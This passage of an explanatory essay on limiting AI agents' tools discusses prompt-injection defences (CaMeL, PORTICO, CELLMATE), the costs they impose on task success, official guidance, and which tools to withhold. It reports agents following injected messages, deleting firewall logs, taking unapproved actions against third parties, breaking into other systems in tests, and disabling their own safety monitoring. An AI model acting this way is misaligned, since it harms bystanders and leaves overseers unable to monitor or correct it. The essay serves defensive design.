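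Santos-Grueiro also tested hiding separately from withholding, by giving the agent a much broader view of what it might request while keeping the same enforcement. The agent still carried out no forbidden actions, so hiding options hadn't made it safer here. With the broader view, it made more requests that PORTICO had to block in one group of tests (84 compared with 67) but fewer in another.

### What happens to task success

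*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tests CaMeL. Many earlier studies used a fixed set of hostile messages, so a defence could do well by recognising their wording. In *AutoDojo*, a language model rewrote each message up to six times, learning from which versions worked. The table compares the results with those for seL4 and PORTICO.

| Design and model | Attacks or violations, without it | With it | Tasks completed, without it | With it |
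| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 tickets, GPT-4o mini | 48% | 7% | 68% | 58% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | Under 1% | 63% | 28% |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70% | 40% |
| PORTICO, Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 0% | 97% | 87% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. PORTICO's figures for violations and completed tasks also come from separate groups of tests. Its 0% violation rate is less impressive than it looks, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what counted as a violation.

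Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL gave the strongest protection, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stopped nearly every attack but more than halved the number of completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences.

CaMeL is harder to justify for Claude Haiku 4.5. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded without any defence. CaMeL reduced that further, but it also lowered the agent's task success by 30 percentage points. That loss is almost certainly not worthwhile for an agent that finds restaurants. It might be for an agent that can empty a bank account, especially since a real attacker could try more than six versions of a message. Newer models probably write better plans, which would reduce the loss in task success, but they also resist more attacks on their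 own, which reduces the benefit of CaMeL.

PORTICO's results suggest that restricted agents fail many tasks because their access is fixed before their needs are known. The agent completed 21% of the tasks when limited to its initial access, and 87% when it could request temporary access to more. In further runs on real software projects, it completed all 42 tasks when access never expired but only 31 with PORTICO, sometimes because the contract ended access too soon and sometimes because the agent failed to ask for it again.

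### Somebody has to write the rules

All these designs require someone to decide what an agent needs. Alhindi took each task's list of functions from AgentDojo's solutions, which is the best possible case, because real users don't supply a solution with the task. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write. Meng and colleagues built a sitemap of 51 GitLab actions by hand, and someone would have to update it whenever GitLab changed the relevant parts of its site.

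Meng and colleagues expect websites to do this work because they want to protect their users. That seems plausible for a bank, but a small shop may never do it, and a shop has less reason than its customers to want a strict spending limit. Companies could write rules for their own employees, or volunteers could maintain them, as they do for ad blockers. If a sitemap omits an action, CELLMATE adds no protection against that action.

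Narrow access also blocks work that nobody foresaw. An agent fixing a program may find the fault in a file outside its contract. An agent using CaMeL can't follow instructions it finds in a document, even if the user wants it to, because it had to finish its plan before opening the document. These failures are safer than a theft, but people who run into them often will be tempted to turn the protection off.

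How much a defence reduces an agent's task success can also depend heavily on the test, so results from one test may greatly understate the loss on another. Ma and colleagues tried Progent, a defence that works out from the user's request which tool calls to allow. On AgentDojo, it reduced task success by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, it cut GPT-4o mini's success from 46.7% to 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%.

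Agents also need protection most when requests are open-ended. When a user specified an action and all its details, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 26% of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document or web page said, such as completing a to-do list, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time, although that figure comes from only 24 cases. CELLMATE would grant no access for such a request, since it can't work out which rules apply. Users would have to read the list themselves and give the agent each task separately, which is much of the work they wanted to avoid.

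## Which tools should an AI agent never receive?

Most published guidance recommends giving an agent as few tools as possible but doesn't name any that every agent should be denied. There is a good case for banning at least those tools that let an agent loosen its own permissions or weaken its own monitoring. Other dangerous tools, such as a shell with open internet access, have enough legitimate uses that it makes more sense to withhold them by default and allow exceptions than to ban them completely.

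### As few tools as possible

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a global community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, defines the problem as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. Excessive agency usually has one or more of three causes: the agent's tools do more than the task requires, the accounts behind those tools have too much access, or the agent can take serious actions without anyone's approval.

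OWASP's main example is an assistant that only has to summarise email but can also send it, which lets an attacker steal mail by sending the user a hostile message. The developer could prevent this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, signing in to the mail service with a read-only credential, or making the user press "Send" on every draft. The read-only credential is probably the strongest protection, because the mail service will reject any attempt to send mail, even if the agent finds another program that uses the same credential.

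OWASP comes closest to naming forbidden tools when it advises developers to avoid, "where possible", open-ended tools such as those that run shell commands or fetch any web address. An agent that has to save its output needs only a tool that writes files, whereas a shell would also let it run any other command. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app makers similar advice. But "where possible" allows a large exception, because programming agents need to run commands to test their work.

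In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten for agents, listing failures such as attackers hijacking an agent's goal or leaked credentials letting it act far beyond its intended scope. The list also introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency adds to least privilege because two agents with identical permissions can differ in how much they do before anyone checks.

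Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's general list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For that edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' views with data on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, said the two matched most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

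### A line at full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, proposed banning a level of autonomy instead of particular tools. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths the developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

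Mitchell and colleagues' security argument concerns the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes and runs its own code and can create a breach that its developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues also compared the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. This finding is a reasoned judgement based on research, product marketing and news reports rather than a measurement.

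Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a well-enforced sandbox would not count. In practice, their proposal is close to a ban on giving an agent a shell without enforced limits. A ban on writing and running code at all would also cover programming agents, which are some of the most useful agents available.

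They also considered the argument that human-level AI would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They replied that people should keep some control even over such a system, and cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example is a good argument for human control over rare, momentous decisions when people have independent evidence to check, but a weaker one for having someone approve an agent's commands all day, when they may know only what the agent shows them.

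### Government advice

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It also advises widening an agent's access in stages and narrowing it again if something goes wrong.

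The agencies illustrate the danger with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

In another example, an agent that installs security updates can write anywhere on a computer's disk. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the employee has no authority over them.

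The agencies are strictest about oversight. They say agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or delegating without approval, "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". It is unclear whether that condition applies only to delegation or also lets an agent change its own privileges if the change is temporary and recorded.

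### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Models must not carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. They must also accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

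The rule about failing a task is meant to stop agents from looking for a workaround when a tool rejects a request. But the rule relies on training, so developers would still need to withhold dangerous tools. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training. It planned to revise the code towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027.

### Six questions

None of these documents gives developers a full method for deciding whether to withhold a particular tool from an agent. Six questions inferred from the disputes over browsers, phones and desktop computers could help, but no standards body has adopted or tested them.

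- Can the harm be undone? A website that misuses a camera generally loses access when the user closes the tab, but a mouse that a website has reprogrammed stays that way.
- Can the person granting the tool understand what it allows? Most people can judge a request to use their camera, while few know what a website could do to a USB device.
- Can the agent use the tool to widen its own authority? Banking trojans do this on Android when they use the accessibility interface to grant themselves more permissions.
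- Does harm fall on people who never agreed? When hijacked home computers flooded Steve Gibson's website, he had no say in how their owners had set them up.
- Would a narrower tool do the job? A file picker lets someone upload a photo without showing the website the rest of the disk.
- Could the tool be taken back later? Browser makers switched off SharedArrayBuffer within days, but they needed years to remove Flash because so many websites used it.

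An ordinary task can raise several of these questions at once. In Australia, an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, the agent couldn't reverse it, and the other customer had never agreed to deal with an agent. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority.

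The table applies the questions to six powers. The answers are for an agent that runs on its user's own computer, uses the user's accounts and reads text from strangers. They are judgements and would change in other settings.

| Tool | Can the harm be undone? | Can the user understand it? | Can it widen the agent's authority? | Can it harm people who never agreed? | Would a narrower tool do? | Could it be taken back? |
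| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading stored passwords | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Fairly easily |
| Access to the whole disk | Not if files leak | Often not | Often | Yes | Usually | With difficulty |
| A shell with open network access | Often not | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Often | With difficulty |
| Unlimited payments | Sometimes | Yes | A little | Sometimes | Yes | Fairly easily |
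| Installing software | Often not | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Usually | With difficulty |
| Changing its own permissions or monitoring | Often not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

The questions are not equally important, so it would be a mistake to add up the bad answers. The most important question is whether the tool lets an agent widen its authority, because such a tool can defeat the limits on the agent's other tools. Whether a narrower tool exists also matters a great deal, because it largely determines how much users lose if the tool is withheld.

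### The case against a permanent list

A list of forbidden tools doesn't account for where a tool is used, though the same tool can be dangerous in one place and nearly harmless in another. An agent with a shell on someone's main computer can read their files and use their accounts. On a temporary computer that holds nothing private and will soon be erased, the same agent can do them little harm.

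Some specialists also need powers that would be reckless to give most people. The Australian Signals Directorate helped write the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, yet it accepts that they have a place in defending computer networks, which is not a low-risk task. In separate guidance for security teams, the Directorate (2026) wrote that AI can significantly improve cyber security but that excessive access can open new paths for attackers. It advises isolating agents and increasing their autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

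Models are improving too. In one evaluation of Claude models, all 720 prompt-injection attempts failed. A permanent list of forbidden tools based on 2025 models might soon include tools that newer models can use safely. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas couldn't download files at launch, but OpenAI lifted that limit within a year.

Users who can't get a tool from a careful maker may turn to a less careful one. Alex Russell made a similar argument about people who install native programs when their browser doesn't provide a function. Users may not even need to switch products, because many agents have a setting that turns the protections off.

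These are good reasons to allow exceptions, but most of them are compatible with a strict default. Under "never by default", an agent lacks a tool until someone responsible adds it for a particular purpose and limits the damage it could do, whereas under "never for any agent", nobody can add it, including the maker. Reversing the default has to take more effort than clicking "Allow", or the default becomes another permission prompt. Apple's protection for system files is a useful model, since a Mac's owner can turn it off only by restarting into the recovery system.

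### Five tools to withhold by default

The case against a permanent ban is strongest for installing software. Programmers constantly need new packages, and an agent that couldn't install any would be much less useful to them. But the agent may install a malicious package, perhaps one that an attacker has named to resemble a trusted package. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. Another option is to let the agent install whatever it needs inside a sandbox that the user can delete. By default, the agent should not be able to install software on the user's main system.

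The case for withholding also holds for a shell with open network access, but only in narrow circumstances. A programming agent needs a shell, but it usually needs to reach only a few internet addresses, such as those of package libraries and documentation. The six agencies suggest human approval before data leaves the network. Approving every connection would soon tire people out, so it is probably better to limit the agent to a list of addresses that someone has checked in advance.

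Some researchers do need an agent that can contact any site. Running it on a temporary computer with no private data protects the researchers but not anyone else. In OpenAI's tests, agents broke into another company's systems. Anyone who makes this exception should also watch what the agent sends out and be able to cut the connection.

A few specialists can justify an exception that gives an agent access to the whole disk. An investigator may want an agent to search every file on a seized computer for evidence. The agent can do this on a read-only copy with no network connection, so it can't alter the evidence or send it anywhere. Most other tasks need much less access. An agent that finds out why a disk is full needs file names and sizes but not contents. In the agencies' scenario about security updates, the agent could delete the firewall logs because it had permission to write everywhere,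 which installing updates did not require.

The risk of unlimited payments is unusually easy for users to understand. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things by themselves, since an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. A spending limit is a simple alternative, but it needs to cover the total as well as each purchase. With a limit of £50 per order, an agent could still spend £1,000 over 20 orders. Adding a weekly limit of £300 would stop it after six £50 orders.

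Probably no one needs an agent with no spending limit, because even a large company can set a high one. Still, people are entitled to take risks with their own money, so refusing one by default seems more reasonable than banning it outright. That argument is much weaker when the money belongs to an employer or a client.

A tool that reads stored passwords comes closest to deserving an absolute ban. One password can give an agent access to everything in an account, and an email password can often be used to reset the passwords to other accounts. Changing the passwords afterwards stops further access but doesn't recover anything an attacker has already taken. An agent also rarely needs to see a password, because a password manager can fill it in.

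Zhou and Zhang describe an even narrower design, in which a separate program called a custodian keeps the credentials. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. The agent never receives the password or a logged-in session that it could use for something else.

The best exception is for security testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, because finding stored passwords is part of the job. The company has agreed to the test and can change the passwords when it ends. Improvements in the model don't justify an exception for a personal assistant, because it can do its work without seeing the passwords.

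### One tool to withhold from every agent

No agent should be able to widen its own permissions or weaken its own monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The arguments for exceptions fail here because an exception would undermine its own conditions. Suppose a company lets an agent change its own permissions for one hour and records every change. If the agent can also change the time limit or the record, neither condition protects the company. If it can't, some control remains outside the agent's reach, which is what the ban is meant to preserve. The agencies' ambiguous rule about timers and records is therefore safe only if the agent can't alter either one or grant itself anything beyond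 what a person has already allowed.

Better models don't solve this problem, because a company learns whether it can trust a model partly by monitoring it. If the agent can interfere with the monitoring, a clean record may mean only that nobody saw the failures.

Researchers sometimes need to test whether an agent would switch off its monitoring. They can give it a decoy monitor to attack while a second monitor, which it can't reach, records what happens. The agent still has no power over its real monitoring, so this isn't an exception to the ban.

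Users also lose little, which makes them less likely to switch to another product. An agent that needs more access can ask for it, and a person or an ordinary program can decide whether to grant it. The delay may be annoying during a long task, but a developer can reduce it by approving a range of extra permissions in advance and letting a separate program grant them as needed.

The ban can allow an agent to give up access partway through a task, provided the agent can't restore that access by itself. It also allows an agent to manage other software's permissions. But two agents must not be able to loosen each other's limits, because an attacker who controlled one could use it to loosen the other's.

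Removing a tool called "change permissions" is not enough to enforce the ban. An agent with a shell may still be able to edit its settings if they are in an ordinary file. Developers need to keep the settings, monitoring software and logs under an account that the agent can't use. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations cover which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as how the agent behaved. For this ban, a tester should try to change the settings and delete the logs using everything the agent can reach, including its shell and any other agents it can instruct.
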